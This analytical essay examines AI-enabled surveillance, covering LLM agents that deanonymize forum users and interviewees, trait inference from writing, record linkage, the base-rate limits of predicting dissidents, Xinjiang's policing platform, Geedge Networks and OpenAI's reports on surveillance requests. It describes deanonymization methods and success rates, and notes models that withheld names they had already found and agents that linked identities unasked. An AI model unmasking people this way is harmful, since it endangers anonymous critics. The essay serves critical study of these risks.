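Investigators can search stored records for what people did in the past, which Schneier calls surveillance "backwards in time". With location records, they can already look for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, turned off, and turned back on an hour later while moving apart, which may indicate a secret meeting. With AI, they could also search old conversations to find out who first suggested a march and whether someone else had told that person to.

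This makes it harder for people to protect themselves by becoming careful later. If a woman joins an opposition group at 25 and encrypts everything from then on, her phone data from the previous ten years still reveals who her friends are, what she is ashamed of and which of her relatives could lose a government job.

Old records can also become more revealing without anyone adding to them. In 2006, the internet company AOL released a large set of search histories without its users' names. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave 40 of these histories to an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as searching the web. They excluded histories in which people searched for their own names and chose ones that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent proposed ten identities that the researchers could corroborate from public sources.

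The researchers picked promising search histories and had no list of the true names to check against, so ten out of 40 is not a success rate for ordinary histories. But the people who typed those searches could not have foreseen an agent like this. Once a history is linked to a name, its searches about illness, debt or family trouble reveal facts about a known person.

### Guessing what people do not say

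A watcher can also infer things that nobody wrote down. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) describes a model that predicted personal traits from the pages that 58,000 volunteers had "liked" on Facebook. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time, and given one gay and one straight man, it could do so 88% of the time. Finding the gay men in a whole town would be much harder, because most men there are straight.

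LLMs can infer personal traits from ordinary writing, without needing neat lists of likes. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess matched human labels about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of what human investigators would cost. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual way of turning across traffic that drivers associate with Melbourne. The labels came from people who had read the same comments, so the score measures how well a model matches a careful human reader, not how often either is correct. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that researchers still lack real-world datasets for testing this kind of inference.

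*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) extended the idea to politics. It tested two models on posts from Debate.org and Reddit, and found that they could reliably identify people's political alignment even from posts that were not explicitly political. Combining guesses from many posts by the same person made the models much more accurate. If a guess from one post is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time over 25 posts and about 98% over 101. In reality the errors are not independent, so combining guesses helps less than this. For example, a model that treats baking sourdough as a sign of left-wing views will make the same mistake on every post a conservative writes about it.

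Watchers can infer personal traits from people's writing without the newest AI models. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that fairly simple statistical classifiers could often beat a naive guess about a Reddit user's personality type, country or gender, though the results varied with the trait and the topic.

An AI model can infer people's traits better than a naive guess would and still be wrong most of the time. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a Gemini model inferred Australians' traits from the advertisements they had seen online. It got their employment status right 62.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for assuming that everybody worked full time. It got their age group right 41.2% of the time, about twice as often as always guessing the most common group, and its misses were usually close. It named the right political party 41.6% of the time. That accuracy is useful to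 an advertiser, but a police force that relied on it would be wrong about most people's party.

These errors probably harm unusual people most. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of six leading models judging texts whose style did not fit the author's age. Formal writing usually comes from older people, and the models misattributed the texts. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and asking them to explain their answers did not correct the mistake. Venkatasubramanian's warning about averages applies here, because a dissident may not resemble the people she is grouped with.

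### Putting names to anonymous accounts

A person who criticises the government under a pseudonym relies on the effort it would take to unmask her. Identifying someone has never required much information. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Some 30,000 postal areas, two sexes and about 29,000 birth dates in 80 years make roughly 1.7 billion combinations for a few hundred million people, so most combinations belong to one person or to nobody. People's posts contain similar clues, but until recently a person had to read the posts to find them.

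Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well AI agents could identify people from their online posts. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They gave an agent a description based on each user's posts, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed, and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

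The 67% figure is the system's recall, the share of people it correctly finds. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, was 90%. A watcher can usually raise one, while lowering the other, by telling the system to answer more or less cautiously.

Another of their tests is closer to what a government with a population register might do. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a setting cautious enough that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compared attributes such as city and employer found 0.1%.

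Both tests probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who publish a link to their real name are not taking much care to conceal it. People who write more are also easier to identify. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users across different film forums at 90% precision, they found 3.1% of those who mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

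The researchers also calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match in the files, a version of the system could still find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct. But they tested it on only 5,000 accounts with no match. Suppose it wrongly named just one in 5,000 such accounts. In a search of ten million accounts, it would find about 90 of the 1,000 matches and give the wrong name to about 2,000 other people. Their calculation holds only if the true error rate is far lower than that, and 5,000 accounts are too few to show that it is.

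*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether newer models could identify people from anonymized interviews. An LLM wrote 822 imaginary interviews using public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best of the 15 model set-ups each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Three models identified 15–28% even without searching the web, apparently because they had learned enough about these people in training.

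Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews in which professionals described how they use AI, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. For someone with a small online presence, that is probably a better guide than 48% to the chance of being identified, though it counts only confirmed matches. Scientists are easier to find because they publish. Lermen and colleagues believe they correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists in the same collection who had discussed their past research.

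The usual ways of anonymising a text gave limited protection. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews in which at least one model had already identified the interviewee, and used software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of them, since a job, a project and a few dates can identify a person as well as a name does. Replacing identifying facts with false ones cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. Several models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. Telling the models to respect people's privacy reduced the rate further, to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where the models then withheld a name, they had already found it.

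The failures can hurt people too, because someone wrongly named may get a visit from the police. When a model's search had turned up the right person but its answer was wrong, it named somebody else 82% of the time.

### Joining separate files

Officials in Xinjiang had plenty of data in 2009, but their databases were not connected. Joining two databases is easy when both use the same identity numbers. Otherwise, somebody has to design a way to recognise that two incomplete, slightly different records belong to the same person.

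In the 2000s Narayanan and Shmatikov identified Netflix customers in a set of film ratings that the company had published without names. Ko and colleagues repeated this with AI agents. They gave an agent a few of one customer's ratings, with some of the scores and dates changed, and asked it to find that customer's record among 1,000 anonymous ones.

| Ratings the agent had | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
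|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

GPT-5 was clearly better than the older method only when it had very little data, and Claude 4.5 was no better even then. With more data, the older method left little room for improvement. The main change is that the work now takes less skill. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to devise an algorithm for film ratings, while the agents followed general instructions in plain language, which someone could easily adapt to hotel bookings or pharmacy records. However, a thousand records is a small pool, and two ratings would narrow down the candidates much less in a country of millions.

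An analyst using AI may learn an anonymous person's name without asking for it. In a separate test, Ko and colleagues gave agents two sources with overlapping clues and an innocuous task. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous person to a real identity in 16 of 20 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that banning requests for identities would not be enough to protect anonymous people.

Surveillance files often contain data that people gave up for another purpose. Ball points out that someone who connects a TikTok account to an online shop for a discount may have tied an anonymous account to a real name and address, and that American federal agencies can legally buy such data in bulk. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Venkatasubramanian cites a jury's finding that Meta had intentionally recorded health information from users of the period-tracking app Flo. *From Democracies to Autocracies*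 (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used by authorities in countries from the United States to China, and found that both democracies and autocracies had used administrative data for law enforcement or political punishment.

Joining files also compounds errors. If each link between two files has a 95% chance of being right, a profile that depends on ten such links has about a 60% chance of being entirely about one person. The official who opens it sees a single file and may not know which parts belong to someone else.

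### Does knowing a person help to persuade them?

A watcher that knows someone's fears and loyalties might try to change her mind instead of threatening her. The results of two large experiments from 2025 appear to conflict on how much personal data helps persuade people.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4. Some of the human and AI opponents were given the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would move towards its side were about 81% higher than in a debate with a human who didn't have it. If the odds were even to begin with, an increase of that size would raise the chance from 50% to 64%. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than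 a human.

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain across 707 political issues. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point, on average, to the change in people's opinions. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to pack its messages with facts and evidence, increased that change much more, but also made the models' claims less accurate.

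The two findings disagree less than they seem to, because Salvi's 81% compares an informed AI with an uninformed human and so doesn't isolate how much the information helped the AI. The estimate is also imprecise, with plausible values ranging from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg's experiment is better evidence on this question because it was far larger and compared personalised AI messages directly with ordinary ones.

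AI may be able to persuade people without data about them. In Salvi's experiment, GPT-4 without such data was roughly as persuasive as a human opponent, and a government could use a model to have far more conversations at once than it could hire people for.

A government would have much more information about a person than a survey collects, including years of private messages, which neither of the 2025 experiments gave a model. Personal data may also be more useful for deciding whom to approach, and when, than for deciding what to say. Target looked for expectant mothers because their habits were about to change, and a government could look for activists who had just lost a job or quarrelled with their friends. But the evidence so far that personal data makes AI's arguments more convincing is weak, and governments have better-tested uses for that data.

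### The same models in unequal hands

Almost anyone, including a stalker or a jealous employer, can afford the few dollars it takes to unmask an account. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. A company can refuse requests to identify people when it sells access to its model, but not when the model runs on someone else's computer.

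AI analysis also helps people who watch the powerful. A journalist with a leaked police database no longer needs a team of researchers to read it, and an activist can search ten years of procurement notices for camera contracts in an afternoon. If both sides had equal access to information about each other, better analysis would leave the balance of power between them roughly unchanged.

Ordinary citizens usually can't use AI to learn as much about the state as the state can learn about them. A state may hold tax files, border records and phone locations for every adult, while a citizen has a few public documents about the state. A tool that extracts twice as much from every record therefore helps the state more. Published tests of AI agents may understate this advantage, because the agents mostly searched the open web. A security agency can match an anonymous account against a complete register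 of the population and demand the account's login records from the company that runs it.

Secrecy widens the gap further. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation by the British campaign group Privacy International, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that British law exempts them from many of the rules that bind others. The group had to infer what the agencies do from leaks, procurement notices and officials' public remarks, so its account is partly guesswork.

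Some groups also can't afford the computing. Reading a million people's messages costs $13,300 a day, or nearly $5 million a year. A national police force could easily afford that, but most campaign groups could not. Rereading the messages with a month of context would cost about $146 million a year. Governments and the largest technology companies could pay that, and both already hold much of the data.

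Authority matters even when the data and computing power are equal. A private snoop who identifies a critic can harass or expose her, whereas the police can search her home, seize her passport and lock her up. The Yangs could use the same model as the police to write a better petition, but they could not use it to find out which officers are waiting at the station, because they have no records of the officers' movements.

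## Can AI predict who will become a dissident?

An AI system that identifies who runs an anonymous account is searching for an existing fact. A government that fears protest would also like to predict which of the millions of people who have never caused it trouble will do so next year. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI will never do this reliably.

A prediction system usually gives each person a risk score, and officials have to choose the score at which the police act. If they set this threshold low, the police catch more real opponents but also harass more harmless people (false positives), some of whom may become opponents as a result. With a higher threshold, the police leave most harmless people alone but miss more real opponents (false negatives), who can then organise while the government believes that everything is calm. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the "calibration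 dilemma".

### Why most flags are wrong

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait a test looks for. Suppose a city has a million people, of whom 100 are real opponents of the government, and a test is 99% accurate both ways, so that it flags 99% of opponents and clears 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 opponents. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. The share of flags that are right is

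99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

The test is rarely wrong about any one person, but there are so many harmless people that most of those it flags are harmless. Real base rates can be even lower. The Irish Times' *China Cables* describes a leaked 2017 bulletin in which a Xinjiang security official counted 1,869,100 Uyghur users of the file-sharing app Zapya and reported that 32 of them had joined terrorist organisations. A test with 99% accuracy would have wrongly flagged about 18,700 people to find those 32.

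A list may still be useful even if only 1% of the names on it are right. In the imaginary city, officers who pick people at random find one opponent in 10,000, while officers who use the list find about one in 100. They can also give everyone on the list a second test, and then a third.

| Tests so far | Opponents still flagged | Harmless people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 |
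| 3 | 97 | 1 |

The table assumes that the three tests' errors are independent, meaning that a harmless person who fails the first test is no more likely than any other harmless person to fail the second. This is rarely true of tests that use the same data. Suppose the police have separate programs to analyze travel, phone calls and relationships. All three would probably flag Parida Qabylqai, the pharmacist in Xinjiang, because all three would pick up her parents in Kazakhstan. If half of the harmless people who fail one test also fail the next, 5,000 are still flagged after the second test and 2,500 after the third, instead of the 100 and one in the table.

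A different source of information helps more than a different program. Asking Qabylqai's boss, for example, would have been a useful second test, though less so if the boss had been afraid to contradict the computer.

### What a better test would change

The figures so far are for a fixed threshold. If the scores of harmless people and of opponents each follow a bell curve with the same spread, we can calculate what happens when officials move the threshold. The table compares the 99% test with one that correctly flags 90% of opponents and clears 90% of harmless people when its threshold is halfway between the two groups' average scores.

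| Harmless people flagged | Opponents found by the 99% test | Opponents found by the 90% test |
|---|---|---|
| 99,990 (10%) | 100 | 90 |
| 9,999 (1%) | 99 | 59 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 94 | 30 |
| 100 (0.01%) | 82 | 12 |

Both tests involve a trade-off, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say. But the better test could find 82 of a government's 100 opponents with 100 false flags, and most governments would be very happy with that result. They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." The arithmetic stays the same, but a better test makes its consequences much less serious for the government. Their claim therefore depends on whether a test anywhere near this good could exist, which is more a question about people and data than about arithmetic.

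A government would also struggle to find out how accurate its test was. Once the police have locked someone up, they cannot observe whether he would have stayed quiet, and a confession under interrogation is poor evidence. They may learn about some of the opponents they missed, but usually only after those people have acted.

### People change what the test looks for

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law was originally about monetary policy, but Anastasopoulos and Lian apply it to surveillance. When people work out which words, journeys or contacts attract the police, they use code words, leave their phones at home or talk in person. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. A model that the police trained on last year's behaviour then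 predicts this year's poorly.

Evasion makes the base-rate problem worse because opponents have more reason than anyone else to avoid detection. If half of the city's 100 opponents learn to avoid every signal the 99% test uses, the test finds about 50 opponents and still flags 9,999 harmless people.

The police can respond by treating evasion itself as suspicious. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes what researchers found when they took apart an app, obtained in 2018, that officers in Xinjiang use to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The app marks 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which people use to get around censorship. It also directs officers to look out for people who often avoid using their front door. Rules like these catch some people who are hiding something, along with many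 who have innocent reasons, such as keeping in touch with a cousin abroad or parking behind the house.

Goodhart's law has limits, however. People can easily stop using a word that gets them flagged, but they can't organise a movement without contacting others. The signals that stay useful for prediction longest will be those produced by activities a movement needs, and even a dissident who hides them successfully has to work more slowly.

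### Bad data from officials and frightened citizens

Local officials also distort the data. *Juking the Stats*, a study of Chinese official statistics, explains that central governments use economic figures as an easy way to monitor lower-level officials, which gives those officials a reason to manipulate the figures. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to manipulate security data too, under-reporting incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerating threats when they demand vigilance. The Xinjiang app scores officials on how well they carry out their tasks, so an officer who never finds anyone suspicious may worry about looking lazy.

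AI could reduce this problem, because a camera or a payment system can send its records straight to the capital. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, makes this point in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*. But a model that predicts dissent needs examples of past dissidents to learn from, and the local police usually decide whom to record as dissidents.

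Citizens who hide their views also make the data less reliable. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how censored text from authoritarian countries affects AI that companies build in democracies, while uncensored text from democracies helps authoritarian governments build AI for repression. Eddie Yang tested the second effect on Chinese censorship. According to *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023), Yang scored ten million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. His simulations suggested that training on more censored data hardly improves such a model, because people who censor themselves don't post examples of what they are afraid to say. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people spoke more freely,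 improved its accuracy significantly. Yang's later summary, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises, when a government most needs it.

This is good evidence about censoring posts, but weaker evidence about predicting who will become a dissident. A censor's model has to recognise dangerous posts after people write them, while a model that predicts dissent has to rely on what people do before they write anything. Truex suggests that prediction has the same problem, because a country that has suppressed most of its dissidents has few examples left to train a model on.

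Large language models are trained on text from all over the world, so their training data already includes some of the uncensored Chinese text that Yang had to add, but the supply is limited. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) points out that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and that the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. Even unlimited training text would not reveal the private opinions of someone who has never told anyone what he thinks.

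### Health codes, bank depositors and blank paper

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's response to Covid. From 2020, an app gave people green, yellow or red health codes, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public building or leave home. The system wrongly gave some people red codes, and they went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. As early as March 2020, a Chinese news site blamed some of these cases on location errors by the phone company China Mobile.

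In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province lost access to their savings after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned customers' health codes red to stop them from travelling there to protest. Depositors protested anyway that July, and the protest ended in violence. In October, somebody hung banners attacking the country's "dictator" from Sitong Bridge in Beijing. The following month, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in what became known as the White Paper protests. Keyword filters can't detect a message on a blank sheet, and it is awkward for the police to explain why holding one is illegal.

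On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of Covid rules since the start of the pandemic. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such a cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash", and argue that it happens when a government can't find a threshold it can accept.

The example shows that mass error can be politically dangerous, but it is weak evidence about whether AI can predict dissidents. The health code was meant to find people who might be infected. Officials in Henan already had a good idea who the angry depositors were, so they did not need to predict anything. They misused the code to restrict those people's movements. Most of the anger in November was about lockdowns, which confined whole districts whether or not an algorithm had misjudged anyone in them. The economy was also suffering, which gave the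 government another reason to change course.

The anti-lockdown protests are better evidence that surveillance and censorship did not prevent a large movement. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, note that the movement grew over several months despite both, and that the China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests, has recorded rising numbers. They accept that there might have been more protests without surveillance. The police could also go after demonstrators afterwards, because by then they were looking for people who had already protested.

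### Checking the flags

Identifying a known suspect is usually far easier than predicting an unknown one, as Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge. If the police already have good reason to put the chance that a man is an opponent at 50%, a positive result from the 99% test raises it to 99%. The same result raises the chance for a random resident of the city from 0.01% to 1%. An identification is also easy to check against a passport, while no document shows what someone will do next year. In 2019 the surveillance system in the Moscow metro identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had held a solo demonstration.

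Follow-up inquiries could still ease the dilemma. In a city of a million, a force with as many officers per person as the Stasi would have about 6,000. If each officer investigated one person a day, they would get through the 10,098 people whom the first test flagged in less than two days. A force with as few officers per person as the one in the Philippines under Marcos would have about 900 and would need over 11 days, so it would fall behind if a new list arrived every week. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as a choice between speed and accuracy, because a system that waits for people to check its alerts loses much of its appeal.

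The inquiries will also be imperfect. If officers clear 90% of the harmless people but also wrongly clear 20% of the opponents, 79 opponents and 1,000 harmless people remain under suspicion. One in 14 of these suspects is a real opponent, compared with one in 100 before the inquiries. The government has narrowed its search from a million people to about 1,100, and if it only watches them more closely, few of the harmless ones need ever know. The dilemma is most severe when the police punish everyone the system flags, and much milder when they treat a flag as a reason to investigate further.

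### A government that accepts the errors

In Xinjiang, follow-up inquiries cleared hardly anyone. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained secret bulletins telling officials how to use the platform's results. China's government called the documents fabrications, but experts who examined them considered them authentic. Of the 24,412 people whom the platform flagged in one week of June 2017, officials sent 15,683 to internment camps and formally arrested 706. The Irish Times reported that they put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being. The bulletins told officials to detain suspects unless they could rule out suspicion. Suspicion is almost impossible to rule out for anyone, so the inquiries could not correct many of the platform's mistakes.

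A leaked list from Aksu prefecture gives some idea of how many mistakes there were. According to RFE/RL, the authorities cited terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining only about 10% of the people on it, and did not accuse even these people of committing or planning violence. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) concludes that the vast majority of people the platform flagged were detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The platform was very bad at finding terrorists, but Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the South China Morning Post (*China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*) that such predictive policing is a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst quoted by ICIJ, thinks the apparent randomness of the investigations was useful to the authorities because nobody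 could be sure of being safe.

The political scientist Jennifer Pan, whom Truex also interviewed, argues that Chinese officials' incentives lead them to tolerate many false positives to avoid any false negatives. The earlier table shows how this would affect their choice of threshold. Suppose the government has only the 90% test and considers missing an opponent 1,000 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless person. The best of the four settings for it is then the one that flags 9,999 harmless people. If it considers missing an opponent 10,000 times as bad, the best is the one that flags 99,990. A government that cares little about innocent people and is terrified of opponents doesn't face much of a dilemma, because it can choose the lowest threshold.

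This calculation treats every false positive as equally harmful to the government, but Pan's explanation of the White Paper protests suggests that this is wrong. She thinks people turned against the Covid controls because the lockdowns disrupted life for a large part of the population. She doubts there will be much backlash if surveillance hurts only a small minority and everyone else notices less street crime. Roberts adds that more accurate AI might cause less backlash, which would strengthen the surveillance system. On this view, better AI would help a government most where treating people as it treated the Uyghurs would risk too much backlash.

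Anastasopoulos and Lian could reply that Xinjiang is a poor model for a whole country. Human Rights Watch cites estimates of up to one million people in the camps, out of about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. To detain people at the same rate nationwide, the Chinese government would have to lock up more than 100 million. It would also need many more guards and police officers, some of whom would have relatives on the lists. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still depend on people to carry out repression, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

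They could also point out that many people who join an uprising have no secret plan. In the earlier example of ten people who each protest only if enough others do, even a perfect record of everyone's past would not show whether the last nine would join. It could show the police who the first man was, and arresting him might keep the other nine at home. But the arrest might also anger someone who had been waiting for others to go first. The police would then have to find a new first man, who might have no history of dissent.

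## Who is using AI for surveillance now, and for what?

Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship and monitoring equipment, has been working on the kind of prediction that Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI will never do reliably. Activists revealed this in September 2025 by publishing about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and its research partner, the state-backed Mesa Lab. Leaks like this are better evidence than advertising because the staff were writing for one another, but they may still describe systems that nobody finished. Much public discussion of AI surveillance fails to distinguish the systems that officials use from those that exist only in a laboratory or a sales pitch.

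### Geedge's attempt to predict critics

*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), by two Vanderbilt University researchers, analyses minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. The teams were exploring how large language models could combine people's location histories, social ties and browsing. They discussed linking movements to online activity in real time, and building profiles of "harmful" people to predict what they would do next and with whom. The New York Times first reported the findings, and NDTV Profit's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* quotes meeting records in which employees discussed using AI to "identify their intent".

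Nobody has shown that the system works or that any police force uses it. Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk* describes the work as being at the research stage, and Benson and Goldstein acknowledge that its predictions may be less accurate than its designers hope. They add that even a poor system could lead the police to target harmless people and spread fear, which is roughly what happened in Xinjiang.

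A shortage of chips may have held the project back. Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the United States banned exports of the best ones to China in October 2022. The American chipmaker Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, including the A800, but Washington restricted those too a year later. In the 2024 files, Geedge's researchers discuss "GPU limitations" and then turn towards knowledge graphs, which are databases of people, things and the links between them. They also look for ways to get more out of the A800s they already have.

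Benson and Goldstein conclude that the restrictions slowed Geedge, and they recommend stricter ones. The timing is consistent with this, but Chinese demand for GPUs was surging at the same time, so Geedge would have had to compete with Alibaba and Tencent for chips even without the restrictions. American officials told reporters that Geedge has enough chips for its current products. They think the most ambitious version of its prediction system would need more advanced chips than China can get, especially if it had to process phone calls and video. The US government has since allowed sales of a better chip, the H200, to vetted Chinese customers, but the Chinese government blocked the orders to encourage Chinese firms to make their own chips.

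Geedge had to fall back on knowledge graphs, but these still threaten dissidents. Police can use them to see whom a dissident phones, though not to infer what she thinks.

### Selling the Great Firewall abroad

The products Geedge has sold are less futuristic. Its main device is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, as Tong and Cai explain in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (2025). Telecoms operators install it to scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic. It uses deep packet inspection, which examines the data passing through a network as well as its destination address. Encryption hides the contents of most messages, but the pattern of the traffic can still reveal which app someone is using. Security agencies can search for people who use virtual private networks and write new rules to block them.

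The files show pilots or full deployments in Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan, as well as in Xinjiang and Fujian in China. Geedge's job advertisements mention postings to Malaysia, Bahrain, Algeria and India, but they show only where the company hopes to send staff.

Geedge began working in Pakistan in 2023, after the Canadian firm Sandvine ended its contract there under pressure from American sanctions. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), Geedge built on the hardware Sandvine left behind. The campaign group Access Now counted 21 internet shutdowns in Pakistan in 2024, and the country's regulator acknowledged more than 100,000 instances of blocked content. These figures show that the government is willing to censor, but they don't measure how much of the censorship depended on Geedge.

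Geedge's customer in Myanmar is the military government that took power in a 2021 coup. Geedge's tools can monitor a person's internet use and locate them during a protest, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies*. But Tong and Cai, writing in December 2025, knew of no direct evidence that anyone had used the equipment to target activists in Myanmar. Geedge did not answer questions from the journalists who investigated it.

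Each government chooses what to block, while Geedge updates the underlying system from China. The company also keeps a shared list of the servers that people use to get around censorship. If officials in Pakistan discover one, officials in Myanmar can block it almost immediately, so people in one country can lose their tools because of someone's mistake in another. Benson and Goldstein worry that Chinese-built systems could also give Beijing secret access to the data those systems collect, but say the files do not show this happening.

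### What Chinese users asked ChatGPT for

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, does not allow access from China, but people there reach it through virtual private networks. Some have asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance. OpenAI bans the accounts it catches and publishes what their users asked for. Four of these requests appear in its *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

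| Reported | What the users described | What ChatGPT supplied | Evidence that anyone used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An assistant that finds calls to attend protests abroad | Sales pitches, proofreading and help with code | Users' own claims, unverified |
| October 2025 | A "probe" that scans foreign social media for political and religious content | Promotional material and project plans | None |
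| October 2025 | Early warning of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs | Help with a proposal | None |
| June 2026 | A system that follows "key persons" online and sends risk alerts | 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data | None |

The Uyghur proposal is the most plausible, because it would have compared transport bookings with police records, which is how the police already stop blacklisted petitioners. This requires a list of names and access to ticket sales, but hardly any AI.

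At least some code for the protest-finding assistant had been written, since one user asked ChatGPT to debug it. The code mostly relied on Llama 3.1 8B, a free model from Meta that is small enough to run on a good home computer. This suggests that limits on advanced chips will do little to stop anyone from sifting social media posts, even if they hamper a project like Geedge's. The promoters claimed that their findings went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain, but they were writing sales pitches and had reason to exaggerate.

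OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes in more detail how the police act on what they know. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning campaigns against critics in China and abroad. He said these involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, and used Chinese AI models running on the operation's own computers. In 2023 the operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. They also published personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website. The user also described making false accusations to the employers or landlords of suspects inside China.

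OpenAI found the website and posts resembling the fake obituary, which makes the user's account more credible. But some of the work achieved very little. ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. The operation apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help, but the YouTube videos that OpenAI traced had only single-digit views. The large staff suggests that AI sped up parts of the operation but did not replace the people who ran it.

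OpenAI can see only what people type into its own products. A police officer who uses a Chinese model won't appear in its reports, so the reports probably miss most of what Chinese agencies do with AI. The company also has a commercial interest in contrasting its "democratic AI" with China's. However, it says that the requests in its October 2025 report looked like the work of individuals rather than government agencies adopting ChatGPT.

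The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, has studied a wider range of Chinese systems. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the state has used them since 2023, including in censorship and criminal justice. The uses include predicting public demonstrations and monitoring prisoners' moods, according to a news article about the work, *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* (2025).

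Predicting a demonstration may only mean noticing that people are planning one online, which software can do fairly well. It is more doubtful that software can judge a prisoner's mood. Psychologists have found that facial expressions are an unreliable guide to what people feel, so if the software relies on faces, a prison could use it every day without learning much about the inmates. *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025) discloses that the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, supported the research. The findings could still be right, but such a sponsor has less reason to fund a study of how often China's systems fail.

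### American agencies buy what they would otherwise need a warrant for

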